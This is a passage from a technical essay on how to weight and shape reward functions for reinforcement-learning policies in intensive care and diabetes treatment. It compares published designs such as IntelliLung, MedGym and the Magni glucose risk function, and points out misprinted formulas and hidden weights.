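The same rate applies to risks, since a policy is trained to maximise expected return. Suppose a patient has a saturation of 86% and a PaO2 of 52 mmHg. Raising PEEP might bring the oxygen readings back into range, but it will certainly push MAP below 60. If it works, all three oxygen readings will recover, gaining 6 points, while the fall in MAP will lose 1. Counting only the next hour, raising PEEP therefore has the higher expected reward whenever its chance of success is better than one in six. Few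 intensive-care doctors would accept that risk if MAP were going to fall to 45.

Yousuf and colleagues don't explain where the weights came from. The later version reportedly used a Delphi panel, but that helps only if the panel had a clear question to answer, because specialists can all agree on a weight of 2 and mean different things by it.

### Three patients on the IntelliLung table

Each of these invented patients has every other measurement in range.

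| Patient | Out of range | Points lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP 45 mmHg | 1 | 11/12 (0.92) |
| B | Heart rate 65 | 1 | 11/12 (0.92) |
| C | PaO2 90 mmHg, SaO2 97%, SpO2 97% | 6 | 6/12 (0.50) |

A clinician would go to patient A at once, because a MAP of 45 can damage the kidneys, heart and brain if it lasts. Patient B needs nothing. A clinician might turn down patient C's oxygen at the next round, though the oxygen trials give little reason to hurry. On the IntelliLung score, patient C is by far the worst off, and patients A and B are equally well off.

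Changing the weights alone can't fully fix this. To rank A below C, the weight for MAP would have to exceed 6, the sum of the three oxygen weights. But then a MAP of 58 or 112 would also reduce the reward by more than 6 points, and neither is usually an emergency. Heart rate has the same problem, since one weight has to cover 65, 115 and 170. A sensible weight therefore depends on which values lie beyond the limit and how often patients reach them.

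### Why a weight depends on its range

Let *h*(*x*) be the harm that one hour at value *x* does to a patient, in any unit that is the same for all measurements. An indicator can only separate "in" from "out". For one measurement taken alone, the weight that fits the harm best (by least squares) is the difference between two averages:

$$w = \text{average } h(x) \text{ outside the range} \;-\; \text{average } h(x) \text{ inside the range}$$

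Moving a limit changes both averages. Here are 100 invented hours of PaO2 readings:

| PaO2 (mmHg) | Hours | Harm per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 55–80 | 50 | 0 |
| 81–150 | 40 | 0 |
| Above 150 | 10 | 5 |

The right weight is the average harm per out-of-range hour. With an upper limit of 80, 50 hours are out of range and the right weight is 1. With an upper limit of 150, only 10 hours are out of range and the right weight is 5. The total deduction is 50 either way, but the higher limit applies it only to the hours that did harm.

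A designer who accepts the trial evidence and raises the upper PaO2 limit to 150 therefore has to set the weight again. In this example, keeping the old weight would make the penalty for the harmful hours a fifth of what it should be. People tend to overlook the need to change the weights, and in experiments by von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), participants changed them far too little when the researchers changed the ranges.

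The IntelliLung table also uses one weight for both ends of each range. A PaO2 of 45 and a PaO2 of 90 each lower the reward by 2 points, although the average harm below the lower limit surely differs from the average harm above the upper limit. Separate weights for the two limits would fix this but would require choosing a few more numbers.

### Swing weighting

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the theory of such trade-offs in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Swing weighting is a simple procedure from the same tradition. It replaces the question "how important is blood pressure?", which has no definite answer, with a question about a particular change in blood pressure. For a target-range reward it could run as follows:

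1. Fix the limits first.
2. For each limit, choose a typical value inside the range and a typical value beyond the limit. The medians in the patient records are a good choice. The change from one to the other is the *swing*.
3. Describe a patient with every measurement in range, and ask each clinician which single swing, lasting one hour, would do the most harm. That swing gets 100 points.
4. Ask which swing is next worst and how bad it is compared with the first. If it is half as bad, it gets 50 points. Continue to the end of the list.
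5. Turn some of the answers into trade-offs between hours and ask whether the clinicians accept them.
6. Compare answers across the panel, discuss the large differences and repeat.

The next table shows invented answers of the kind a panel might produce. In this example, the panel has merged the oxygen readings, moved two limits and left some ranges open on one side.

| Limit crossed | Swing | Points |
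|---|---|---|
| MAP below 60 mmHg | 70 to 50 | 100 |
| Saturation below 88% | 92% to 82% | 90 |
| pH below 7.30 | 7.38 to 7.15 | 60 |
| Heart rate below 50 | 80 to 40 | 30 |
| Heart rate above 109 | 90 to 135 | 25 |
| PaCO2 above 55 mmHg, pH unchanged | 45 to 70 | 20 |
| PaO2 above 150 mmHg on extra oxygen | 75 to 220 | 10 |

A patient's heart rate can't be both too slow and too fast, and their oxygen can't be both too low and too high, so the largest possible loss is 100 + 90 + 60 + 30 + 20 = 300 points. Patient A loses 100 points and scores 0.67. Patients B and C lose none and score 1. Much of that improvement comes from the two limits the panel moved, which is another reason to set limits and weights together.

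Step 5 catches careless answers. For example, the table implies that an hour at a MAP of 50 is as bad as four hours at a heart rate of 135. If the panel finds that absurd, it has to change one of the two numbers.

The wording of a swing also affects the weight clinicians give it. The table holds pH constant for the swing in PaCO2, because otherwise clinicians would count the harm of acidic blood under both variables. Asking them to weigh a drop in SpO2 to 82% while SaO2 and PaO2 stay normal would similarly have revealed that oxygenation was being counted more than once, because the most likely explanation for such a drop is a badly placed finger clip.

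Swing weights are still opinions. The procedure makes sure that all panel members answer the same question, but they may be wrong about which values harm patients.

### Equal weights and expert judgement

Equal weights seem to avoid the problem, and Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) makes a respectable argument for them: they often predict an outcome nearly as well as carefully fitted weights. When the measurements rise and fall together, the total hardly depends on the weights.

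But a treatment policy can improve one measurement while worsening another. When higher PEEP improves oxygenation but lowers blood pressure, the weights determine whether the change counts as an improvement overall. Equal weights still favor some organs, since an organ with three measurements gets three times the weight of an organ with one. With equal weights on the seven IntelliLung measurements, patients A and B score 6/7 (0.86) and patient C scores 4/7 (0.57), the same order as before.

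Most designers ask experts instead. Lee and colleagues, whose system advises on ventilation as patients wake from anaesthesia, add up five penalties:

$$\text{penalty} = v_{\text{apnoea}} + \alpha_1 v_{\text{SpO2}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{HR}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{SBP}} + \alpha_4 v_{\text{PIP}}$$

The reward has terms for time without breathing (apnoea) beyond 6 seconds, SpO2 below 97%, and 20% rises in heart rate, systolic blood pressure and peak airway pressure. The apnoea term has no weight of its own, so the other four weights are set relative to it. Anaesthesia experts set those weights from their own knowledge. The article doesn't give the values or describe how the experts chose them, so a reader can't tell how much apnoea the system would allow to avoid a jump in blood pressure.

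The study's results don't show whether the constants are right. Its main outcome was the time during which SpO2 was below 95%, or heart rate or systolic pressure had changed by more than 20%. Patients spent longer in that state when clinicians departed further from the system's advice. But the outcome treats a second of low oxygen and a second of fast heart rate as equally bad, and it overlaps heavily with the reward, so quite different constants might have produced a similar result.

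### Weights from clinicians who rank cases

Clinicians are often better at comparing patients than at assigning numbers. The best-documented attempt to use this skill comes from diabetes care, where patients wear sensors that record their glucose day and night. Doctors usually judge glucose control by the share of time between 70 and 180 mg/dl, a target-range score for a single variable. This score treats low and high glucose alike, although low glucose can cause a seizure within an hour and high glucose does its damage mostly over years.

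Klonoff, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia*, collected 14-day glucose traces from 225 adults on insulin. They recruited 330 clinicians from six continents, all of whom read such traces regularly. Each clinician ranked 15 traces from best to worst, in sets of five, and each trace received 22 independent rankings. The researchers averaged the ranks and converted them to a scale from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). They then used regression to find the weights that best reproduced the clinicians' order:

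$$\text{GRI} = 3.0\,L_2 + 2.4\,L_1 + 1.6\,H_2 + 0.8\,H_1$$

Each symbol is the percentage of time glucose spends in a range: *L*₂ below 54 mg/dl, *L*₁ from 54 to 69, *H*₂ above 250, and *H*₁ from 181 to 250. The index has a maximum of 100. By these weights, an hour below 54 mg/dl is as bad as 3.75 hours between 181 and 250.

The index accounts for about 90% of the variation in the clinicians' rankings, compared with 82% for time in range. Among patients with roughly 50% of their time in range, the clinicians' rankings ranged from 44 to 97, depending on where the patients' glucose was the rest of the time. Two patients had almost the same index, 76 and 75, although the first spent 31% of the time in range and the second, who had a lot of low glucose, spent 55%.

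A designer could copy this method for ventilation by showing intensive-care doctors a few hundred 24-hour charts with the outcomes hidden. If PaO2, SaO2 and SpO2 always moved together in those charts, a regression could not reliably separate their weights. Klonoff and colleagues had to drop time in range from their regression because it equals 100% minus the other four percentages, and they dropped another measure because it correlated too strongly with the rest. The charts would also need to include enough dangerous values, which are rare. The glucose traces were below 54 mg/dl for 1.2% of the time on average, so the largest weight in the formula is based on a small share of the data.

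More seriously, the clinicians ranked the traces without being told what "worse" meant. Some may have thought of seizures, others of blindness in twenty years, and others of how hard the patient would be to treat. Klonoff and colleagues name the lack of clinical outcomes as the study's most important limitation. Michael Kohn, one of the researchers, said in Healio's *Glycemia Risk Index provides new tool for assessing glycemic control with CGM* (2022), "If the clinician's rankings are right, then the formula is right," but called the step from rankings to patients' outcomes a leap of faith. *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, still calls for studies of how well the index predicts long-term complications.

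A ranking study recovers what clinicians believe at the time, including their shared mistakes. If a panel had ranked intensive care glucose charts in 2005, between the Belgian trial and NICE-SUGAR, the resulting weights would probably have favoured tight control, which NICE-SUGAR later linked to more deaths. Weights inferred from past treatment, by contrast, mix clinicians' aims with the effects of habit and staffing.

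### Weights from deaths in the records

A designer can derive the weights from a regression on mortality, which seems to make them reflect harm instead of opinion. The designer counts the hours each patient spent beyond each limit, fits a model that predicts death from those counts, and uses the coefficients as weights.

But the coefficients measure how well an abnormal hour predicts death, which may differ greatly from how much correcting it would help the patient. In the invented hospital where only severity affected survival, a logistic regression on PaO2 alone would give the lower limit a weight of 0.82 and the upper limit 0.45. These weights are the differences in the log odds of death from the middle range, but correcting PaO2 in that hospital would save nobody.

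If three oxygen readings nearly always move together, the data can show how much they matter in total but not how to divide that total among them. The regression might return weights of 3, −2 and 0.5, and the negative weight would reward the policy for pushing that reading out of range. Designers can prevent this by forcing all the weights to be positive or, more cleanly, by merging the readings first.

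Randomised trials provide better evidence about harm. They don't provide enough to set every weight in a table, but they can show that a table is bad. In LOGICAL, the group that would have scored higher on the IntelliLung table recovered no better. Any method that makes half of the score depend on a saturation of 97% needs a justification that accounts for this result.

### Weights from a payment contract

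In *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose rewards for treating chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, with weights taken from an insurer. The policy receives one reward when a patient first improves by a meaningful amount, another at an intermediate step such as reaching the full dose of a drug, and a third when the condition is under lasting control. Each action also has a cost.

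They write that most rewards in this field are justified only by their plausibility to clinicians, whereas theirs "inherits its validity from CMS itself". CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, runs the American public insurance scheme for older people. In July 2026 it launched ACCESS, a programme that pays organisations a yearly amount per patient and withholds half of it until the results are known.

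The idea has some merit because CMS publishes its targets, dates them and bases them on clinical guidelines. Most designers don't do all of this for their limits. But the payment rule differs from the reward in ways that matter for the weights.

According to CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, an organisation meets a measure if the patient either improves enough or reaches control. For a patient who starts with a systolic pressure of 160 mmHg, reaching 145 is enough for that year's payment, and going on to 128 adds nothing to it. The proposed reward gives credit at each of three milestones (improvement, an intermediate step and control), so the same patient would earn it three times. Singh and colleagues argue that improvement and control should have about equal weight because the contract treats them equally, but the contract treats them as alternatives, not as separate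 rewards of equal size. The contract has no intermediate step. Singh and colleagues suggest weighting that step at least as highly as the other two, so its weight is their own choice.

The payer counts a patient as a success only if every required measure meets its target, so it doesn't add measures together either. If someone with diabetes meets the targets for blood pressure and blood sugar but not for weight, the payer counts that patient as a failure, whereas the proposed reward would give credit for the two conditions that improved. An organisation receives full payment once half of its patients succeed, so further successes bring in no more money. Below that level, the payment falls in proportion. In CMS's request for applications, an organisation with a 40% success rate gets 80% of the full amount.

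Some of the limits also differ. Singh and colleagues define controlled diabetes as an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over about three months) below 7.0%, while the payer's limit is 7.5%, so a patient at 7.2% counts as controlled under the contract but not under the reward. For kidney disease, according to CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026), organisations only have to submit the baseline test results, so payment doesn't depend on whether kidney function gets better or worse.

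CMS sets the dollar amounts to match the expected cost of providing care, not to measure health. An organisation can earn $420 in the first year for a patient with diabetes, kidney disease or heart disease, and $210 in a follow-on year. For chronic pain it can earn $180. CMS is not claiming that a year of controlled diabetes is worth 2.3 times a year of pain relief, or that keeping a patient well is worth half as much as getting them well.

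The payer hasn't validated the rule yet. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* describes the programme as a 10-year test of whether this payment method improves health, and some applicants may be placed in a randomised control group. The first 12-month care periods began in July 2026 and haven't ended. The targets also changed before the launch. The request for applications used a 10 mmHg fall in blood pressure as its example of sufficient improvement, but the later document requires 15 mmHg.

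CMS also monitors for overtreatment and can remove organisations that persist in it. This safeguard is not part of the payment formula, so a designer who copies only the formula loses it. The weights therefore do not inherit validity, and the limits inherit it only if the designer copies them exactly. Exact copies are as good as the guidelines they are based on.

### What adding assumes

Every method so far produces weights for a sum, and using a sum means assuming that one abnormality doesn't change the harm of another. In the IntelliLung table, a fall in MAP from 70 to 45 lowers the reward by 1 point whether the patient's saturation is 92% or 80%.

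The body doesn't work that way, because blood flow and oxygen content multiply. The amount of oxygen that reaches the tissues each minute is roughly

$$\text{delivery} = \text{blood flow} \times 1.34 \times \text{haemoglobin} \times \text{saturation}$$

Tissues can extract about two thirds of the oxygen that reaches them. A patient with 100 g of haemoglobin per litre whose tissues use 230 ml of oxygen a minute therefore needs at least 345 ml delivered each minute.

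| Blood flow (litres per minute) | Saturation | Delivery (ml per minute) | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 637 | Yes |
| 5 | 80% | 536 | Yes |
| 3 | 95% | 382 | Barely |
| 3 | 80% | 322 | No |

When low blood pressure comes from low flow, as in heart failure, a patient may survive either abnormality alone for a while but not both together. The table is a simplification, because in septic shock flow can be high while MAP is low, but it shows why the second abnormality can be much worse than the first.

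Swing weighting can test whether the harms of two abnormal measurements simply add. The panel values the same fall in mean arterial pressure (MAP) twice, once for a patient who is otherwise fine and once for a patient whose oxygen saturation is already 80%. If the harms add, the two values will be the same. If the second is larger, the designer can include an extra deduction for hours when both measurements are out of range. Seven measurements form 21 pairs, which is too many to ask about, so the panel would name the two or three pairs that worry it most.

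Keeney and Raiffa describe a more economical form, which handles every pair with one extra constant, *K*. For two abnormalities with separate harms *d*₁ and *d*₂, the combined harm is

$$d_1 + d_2 + K\,d_1 d_2$$

If *K* is zero the harms add, and if it is positive they compound. But a single constant can't cover every pair of vital signs, because in some pairs one abnormal value compensates for the other. When blood pressure is low, a heart rate of 120 is often the body's way of keeping blood flowing. Slowing it to 90 with a drug would earn a point but could make the patient worse.

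The return sums the hourly rewards, so it makes the same assumption about time. Apart from discounting, it penalizes six separate hours of low blood pressure as much as six in a row, though organs probably recover more easily from the separate hours.

### An override for severe values

A reward that adds up scores can also stay high when one measure is dangerously out of range, because good scores on the others offset it. De Carlo, Tosca and Magni (2025), in *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning*, guard against this in a reward for dosing givinostat. The drug treats polycythaemia vera, a blood cancer in which the bone marrow makes too many cells. Doctors want to keep platelets, white cells and haematocrit (the share of blood volume that red cells take up) in range at the same time. Too high a dose can push platelets and white cells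 dangerously low.

Each measure earns up to 10 points for its level at the end of a treatment cycle, 7 for the share of days in range and 5 for a favourable trend, for a maximum of 66 across all three. De Carlo and colleagues gave the final level the most weight because doctors use it to adjust the dose. They use the same weights for all three measures, so a point gained on platelets offsets a point lost on haematocrit, but they don't separately justify this choice.

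The sum applies only while the patient is out of serious danger. If platelets fall below 75 × 10⁹ per litre or white cells below 3 × 10⁹, the reward is zero. Without this rule, a patient with 70 × 10⁹ platelets and ideal values for the other two measures would score at least 44 of the 66 points.

In simulated patients, policies trained for each individual brought all three measures into range in 93% of cases and avoided severe toxicity in every case. A single policy for all patients brought them into range in 77% of cases, below the 83% achieved by the clinical trial's dosing rules. Both kinds of policy learned from the same reward, so the override can't fully explain why the individual policies did better.

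The next table adds a similar rule to the IntelliLung score, with a reward of zero whenever MAP is below 50.

| Patient | IntelliLung | Equal weights | Swing example | IntelliLung with override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (MAP 45) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0 |
| B (heart rate 65) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.92 |
| C (PaO2 90, saturations 97%) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.50 |

The override ranks patient A last, as a clinician would, without requiring anyone to agree on how many hours of high oxygen are as harmful as an hour of shock. It doesn't help compare patients B and C, which still requires better limits and weights.

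The drawback is that once the reward is zero, nothing can lower it further. A patient with a MAP of 45 and a saturation of 92% scores the same as one with a MAP of 45 and a saturation of 70%, so if the policy can't restore the blood pressure within the hour, that hour's reward gives it no incentive to protect the oxygen supply. Lee and colleagues' reward has a similar problem because it can't fall below −20, however many things go wrong. Subtracting a large fixed amount for each severe value would avoid this, because a second emergency would still lower the reward.

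With an override, false and outdated readings also distort the score more. A blocked arterial line can show a MAP of 45 in a patient who is well. If the override also covered pH, one sample at 7.05 would hold the score at zero until the next sample, even if the patient had recovered within the hour. An override therefore works best on measurements that arrive continuously, and a designer could require a second low reading before it takes effect.

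## Shaping the reward near the limits

The IntelliLung score gives no points for a MAP of 35 or 59 mmHg and a full point for 60. Yet 59 and 60 are practically the same pressure, and 35 can be fatal. A designer can keep this step or replace it with a slope, a reward that changes gradually with the measurement. A slope can reflect severity, but it requires choosing more numbers, and some published formulas contain weights that their designers probably didn't intend.

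### What a step rewards

Blood pressure fluctuates, so treatment shifts its average instead of fixing its value. Suppose a patient's MAP follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg around a mean μ. Ignoring the upper limit, the expected value of the indicator is the probability that MAP is at least 60:

$$P(\text{MAP} \ge 60) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu - 60}{8}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows how much the reward changes when the mean rises by 5 mmHg. The last column instead uses a linear penalty of one unit for every mmHg below 60.

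| Rise in mean MAP | Gain with a step | Gain with a slope |
|---|---|---|
| 35 to 40 | 0.005 | 5.0 |
| 45 to 50 | 0.075 | 4.7 |
| 55 to 60 | 0.23 | 3.1 |
| 65 to 70 | 0.16 | 0.9 |
| 70 to 75 | 0.075 | 0.3 |

A step reward gives almost no credit for improvement in the sickest patients. When mean arterial pressure rises from 45 to 50 mmHg in a patient in shock, the reward is the same as when it rises from 70 to 75 mmHg in a stable patient. A sloped reward gives most of its reward for improvement in the patients with the lowest pressure.

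The step at the limit is less harmful than it looks in the table if the patient eventually gets into range, because the return includes rewards from later hours. At a discount factor of 0.99, a point earned six hours from now keeps 94% of its value, so a policy can still learn to start a slow recovery. But the step gives no credit for improvement when a patient can't reach the range. For example, a ventilator policy might raise MAP from 40 to 50 by lowering PEEP, while any further rise depends on drugs the policy doesn't control.

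The effect also depends on how much the readings vary. If the standard deviation is 3 mmHg instead of 8, raising the mean from 45 to 50 adds only 0.0004.

### Sigmoids and the units they use

Prasad and colleagues rounded the corners of each range with sigmoids, S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1. Their reward for vital signs at each 10-minute step is

$$C_1\sum_v\left[\sigma(v_t - v_{\min}) - \sigma(v_t - v_{\max}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\right] - C_2\max\left(0,\ \frac{|v_{t+1}-v_t|}{v_t} - 0.2\right)$$

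where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, *v* is a vital sign with its two limits, and the constants *C* are weights. For a heart-rate range of 70–109, the two sigmoids together give 0.02 at 66 beats per minute, 0.5 at 70 and 0.98 at 74. This is still nearly a step, and rates of 40 and 60 both score about zero.

Each sigmoid does most of its rising within 4 units of the limit, whatever the unit is. For heart rate that means 4 beats per minute, but for pH it means 4 pH units, far more than a living patient's pH can change. With a pH range of 7.30–7.45, the sigmoids give 0.0375 at pH 7.4 and 0.0346 at pH 6.8. A fall from a healthy pH to one that few patients survive therefore lowers the reward by 0.003, while a heart rate of 60 instead of 90 lowers it by 1, about 340 times as much. The formula can't correct this because it has a single constant, *C*₁, for all vital signs.

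Prasad and colleagues may have rescaled the vital signs first, but their paper describes no such step and doesn't give the values of the constants. The size of the problem also depends on the limits. Their hospital's checklist has no upper limit for pH, and without one the same fall in pH would lower the reward by 0.15, leaving a gap of about 7 to 1.

Rescaling changes the balance again. Suppose a designer divides each measurement by its standard deviation, say 0.1 for pH and 20 for heart rate. With the two-sided ranges, the penalty is now 0.35 for the fall in pH and 0.15 for the lower heart rate. The pH change has gone from 340 times less important to twice as important, though the weights are unchanged. Such unintended shifts matter because Prasad and colleagues report that their method was considerably sensitive to the relative weights of the reward's parts.

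The last part of the formula penalises changes of more than 20% between consecutive readings. A jump in heart rate from 90 to 120 is a 33% change and lowers the reward by 0.13 × *C*₂, but pH would have to drop from 7.4 to below 5.9 to trigger the penalty. The penalty also applies to recoveries. If staff clear a blocked breathing tube and saturation climbs from 70% to 90%, the reward falls by 0.09 × *C*₂. A designer could avoid both problems by penalising only changes away from the range and choosing a threshold for each measurement in its own units.

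Wang and colleagues apply sigmoids to the SOFA score in MedGym, their simulated environment. SOFA has several thresholds for each organ, so the unsmoothed score is already a staircase:

$$\text{SOFA} = \sum_i\sum_k w_{i,k}\,\mathbf{1}\left[d_i(v_i - \tau_{i,k}) \ge 0\right]$$

Here τ is a threshold, *w* is the weight of that level, and *d* is +1 if high values are bad and −1 if low values are. MedGym replaces each indicator with a sigmoid so that the reward also changes between thresholds. Its cutoffs for oxygen saturation are 94%, 90%, 85% and 80%, so a patient whose saturation falls from 92% to 78% loses reward in stages. Graded thresholds like these are a good compromise because clinicians can discuss each one separately.

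The formula uses measurements in raw clinical units, and the paper doesn't state how steep the sigmoids are. If they were as steep as those of Prasad and colleagues and each level counted one point, raising a vasopressor dose from 0.01 to 0.5 µg/kg/min would add about 0.5 points to the severity score instead of 3.

### Penalties that grow with distance

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEN*, trained a policy for tube feeding in intensive care, which sets calories, protein and water every four hours. Part of its reward depends on blood glucose, phosphate and sodium. For a range with midpoint *c* and half-width *w*, they measure the deviation as *u* = (*x* − *c*)/*w* and apply a reverse-Huber penalty, which is linear near the midpoint and quadratic further away:

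$$\text{reward} = 1 - \begin{cases} |u| & \text{if } |u| \le 1 \\ (u^2+1)/2 & \text{if } |u| > 1 \end{cases}$$

The reward is 1 at the midpoint of the range, 0 at either limit, −1.5 at two half-widths from the midpoint and −4 at three. It is continuous at each limit, with the same slope just inside and just outside.

Dividing each deviation by the half-width of its range removes the units but makes the width a hidden weight. The sodium range is 135–145 mmol/l and the glucose range is 100–180 mg/dl, so a sodium of 120 and a glucose of 300 both score −7.5. Narrowing the sodium range would increase the penalty for every sodium deviation.

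The curve is also symmetric, which doesn't suit glucose. A glucose of 30 mg/dl, which can cause a coma, scores the same as 250. Even zero would score −5.6, which is better than the score for 300. Inside the range, moving from 110 to 140 earns 0.75, although the designers regard both as acceptable.

Tan and colleagues weighted the three measurements equally because they had no strong evidence for favouring one. But before adding the rewards, they divided each by its median absolute value in the data. The reward is zero at the limits, so a measurement that is usually near a limit has a small median and gets a larger effective weight. If the medians were 0.3 for sodium and 0.6 for glucose, the same deviation *u* would count twice as much for sodium.

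They also average the readings over a period before scoring them, four hours for glucose. This reduces noise, but readings of 60 and 220 average 140 and earn the maximum reward. *GUIDE* (2026), which describes a system that advises people with type 1 diabetes, avoids this by scoring each of the next hour's 12 predicted glucose values and adding up the rewards.

MedGym has a second setting, for patients with acute low blood pressure, with a different kind of curve. The MAP reward is 1 between 65 and 80 mmHg and falls quadratically on either side:

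$$\text{reward} = \max\left(-2,\ 1 - \left(\frac{\text{distance from the range}}{12.5}\right)^2\right)$$

The next table compares four shapes for MAP. The first three use the IntelliLung range of 60–109, and the sigmoid column omits the constant ½.

| MAP (mmHg) | Step | Sigmoids, raw units | Reverse-Huber | MedGym (65–80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0 | 0.00 | −1.54 | −2.00 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.00 | −1.15 | −2.00 |
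| 50 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.49 | −0.44 |
| 59 | 0 | 0.27 | −0.04 | 0.77 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| 70 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 105 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.16 | −2.00 |

Only the reverse-Huber curve rewards a rise in MAP from 35 to 40. MedGym's reward reaches its floor of −2 at a MAP of about 43, so a rise that stays below that adds no reward, just as with a step. The reward is also at its floor above about 102, so a patient with a MAP of 105 gets the same score as one with a MAP of 35. MedGym's separate penalty for high lactate, a sign of poor blood flow, would probably distinguish the two patients.

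A floor on the reward protects against false readings. Without one, a typing error that turns a sodium of 140 into 14 would score −317 on the reverse-Huber curve, enough to cancel hundreds of good readings. The best place for the floor is the most extreme value a designer would believe. For MAP, that might be 30 mmHg, the lowest value in the IntelliLung records.

### The Magni risk function for glucose

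Researchers who use reinforcement learning to dose insulin often use a curve that treats low and high readings differently. Emerson, James and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, give the Magni risk function as

$$\text{risk}(b) = 10\left[3.5506\left((\ln b)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\right)\right]^2$$

where *b* is glucose in mg/dl. The reward is the negative of the risk. The risk is zero at about 139 mg/dl and 25 at both 70 and 280. Because of the logarithm, it rises much faster on the low side. A glucose of 40 is as bad as one of about 510, whereas the reverse-Huber curve equates 40 with 240.

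This curve also contains weights. An hour at 50 mg/dl counts as much as 5.8 hours at 215 mg/dl. That ratio is 3.75 in the index that Klonoff and colleagues fitted to clinicians' rankings, so both give the low reading more weight, but the curve does so more strongly.

The asymmetry affects where a controller should aim. Emerson and colleagues ran a conventional insulin controller on simulated patients with targets from 100 to 200 mg/dl. Total risk was lowest at a target of 160, even though the risk curve is lowest at 139. Glucose fluctuates, and a higher target leaves more room before a dip carries a high risk.

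Copying such a formula is riskier than it looks. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, correctly describe a risk of 25 at 70 and 280. But their printed formula has a bracket in the wrong place and a slightly different constant:

$$10\left(3.35506\,(\ln b)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\right)^2$$

This gives 553 at 70 mg/dl and 1,087 at 280, with a minimum near 3 mg/dl. A policy trained on it would earn more reward by driving glucose down to a lethal level. Fox and colleagues' policies controlled glucose well in simulation, so their code presumably uses the correct formula. *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has the same misplaced bracket.

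*Diabetes Lifestyle Medicine Treatment Assistance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the bracket in the right place but gives glucose in mmol/l, while the formula's constants are meant for mg/dl. As written, the formula assigns a risk of 598 to a healthy 5 mmol/l and only 188 to a very high 20 mmol/l, so it would reward raising glucose. This error, too, may be only in the text.

Correct versions can also use different constants. *Model Predictive Control of glucose concentration in subjects with type 1 diabetes* (Magni, Raimondo and colleagues, 2008) uses the same form, but its constants give a risk of 10 at 190 mg/dl instead of 5. A designer can catch most such errors by calculating the reward at five or six values and asking a clinician whether the order of the rewards makes sense.

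### Comparisons of steps and slopes

Studies of glucose control have also compared the two approaches directly. Fox and colleagues tried time in range, a step reward, and found that the Magni function led to less low blood sugar in their simulated patients. But the Magni reward is never positive, so an agent can score better by ending an episode early, and in their simulator an episode ended when glucose became dangerously low or high. They therefore added a penalty of 100,000 for ending that way.

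In *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023), Beolet, Adenis and colleagues trained policies on records from 100 users of a commercial artificial pancreas, a device that measures glucose and doses insulin automatically. With a 0-or-1 reward, the policy sometimes failed to bring glucose down after meals. They concluded that the reward wasn't informative enough at high glucose levels, where a fall from 300 to 250 earns nothing. A 0-or-1 reward for MAP has the same problem, because a rise from 35 to 40 also earns nothing.

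The team also checked how closely each candidate reward tracked standard measures of glucose control over a day. The Magni function was among the worst at tracking time in range. This is weak evidence against it, because time in range is the daily total of a reward that is 1 inside the range and 0 outside it, so the test favours rewards that resemble this step function.

These results suggest that slopes can make training easier. They come from simulated patients, however, and concern glucose readings, not survival or complications.

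Beolet and colleagues also show that a designer doesn't have to use the same reward shape for training and reporting. In fitted Q evaluation, they replace the training reward with an indicator for the target range. The estimated return is then the share of time in range divided by 1 − γ. At a discount factor of 0.99, a return of 70 means the patient would spend 70% of the time in range. Clinicians can understand that percentage, but a total Magni risk of 24,000 means little to them.

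### When each shape suits

Clinicians already work with thresholds such as "keep MAP above 65", and they can check a step reward against a chart. A step also limits the damage from a wildly wrong reading, because a false MAP of 10 loses no more reward than a true 59. But a step is more sensitive to small errors. If the true MAP is 61 and the monitor's error has a standard deviation of 3 mmHg, 37% of single readings will fall below 60 and lose the full point of reward.

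Slopes require more decisions. Seven measurements with two limits and one weight each already need 21 numbers, and a separate steepness on each side adds 14. The trials provide little evidence for choosing the steepness. Still, a rough slope can be better than none. Nobody knows exactly how much worse a MAP of 35 is than a MAP of 59, but it is certainly wrong to treat them as equally bad, as a step does.

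The panel that sets the weights can also set the slope of the reward. In the swing-weighting example, it gave 100 points to a fall in MAP from 70 to 50. It could also score falls from 70 to 55 and from 70 to 40, and the designer could connect the scores with straight lines. This avoids hidden weights from units or range widths, because clinicians have judged the points that the lines connect.

A reward can also combine a slope with a step penalty for emergencies. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) uses the Kovatchev risk index, a curve similar to Magni's, and adds a penalty of 15,000 when predicted glucose is 39 mg/dl or lower. At 40 mg/dl the Kovatchev risk is only about 36, so a prediction error of 1 mg/dl can change the penalty about 400-fold. Smaller penalties added in steps from 54 mg/dl down would make the reward depend less on a single prediction.

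For IntelliLung, the lower limits for MAP, pH and oxygen saturation are the best candidates for slopes, because the danger grows as values fall further below them and patients may need hours to recover. The reward should stay flat inside the range, so that the policy doesn't adjust the ventilator just to move a patient from one acceptable value to another. The reward for heart rate can keep its step, since the ventilator has little influence on heart rate. If the designer keeps an upper limit for PaO2, a gentle slope above it would fit the trial results better than a sudden loss of 2 points at 81 mmHg.

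## Combining the range score with survival and ventilation time

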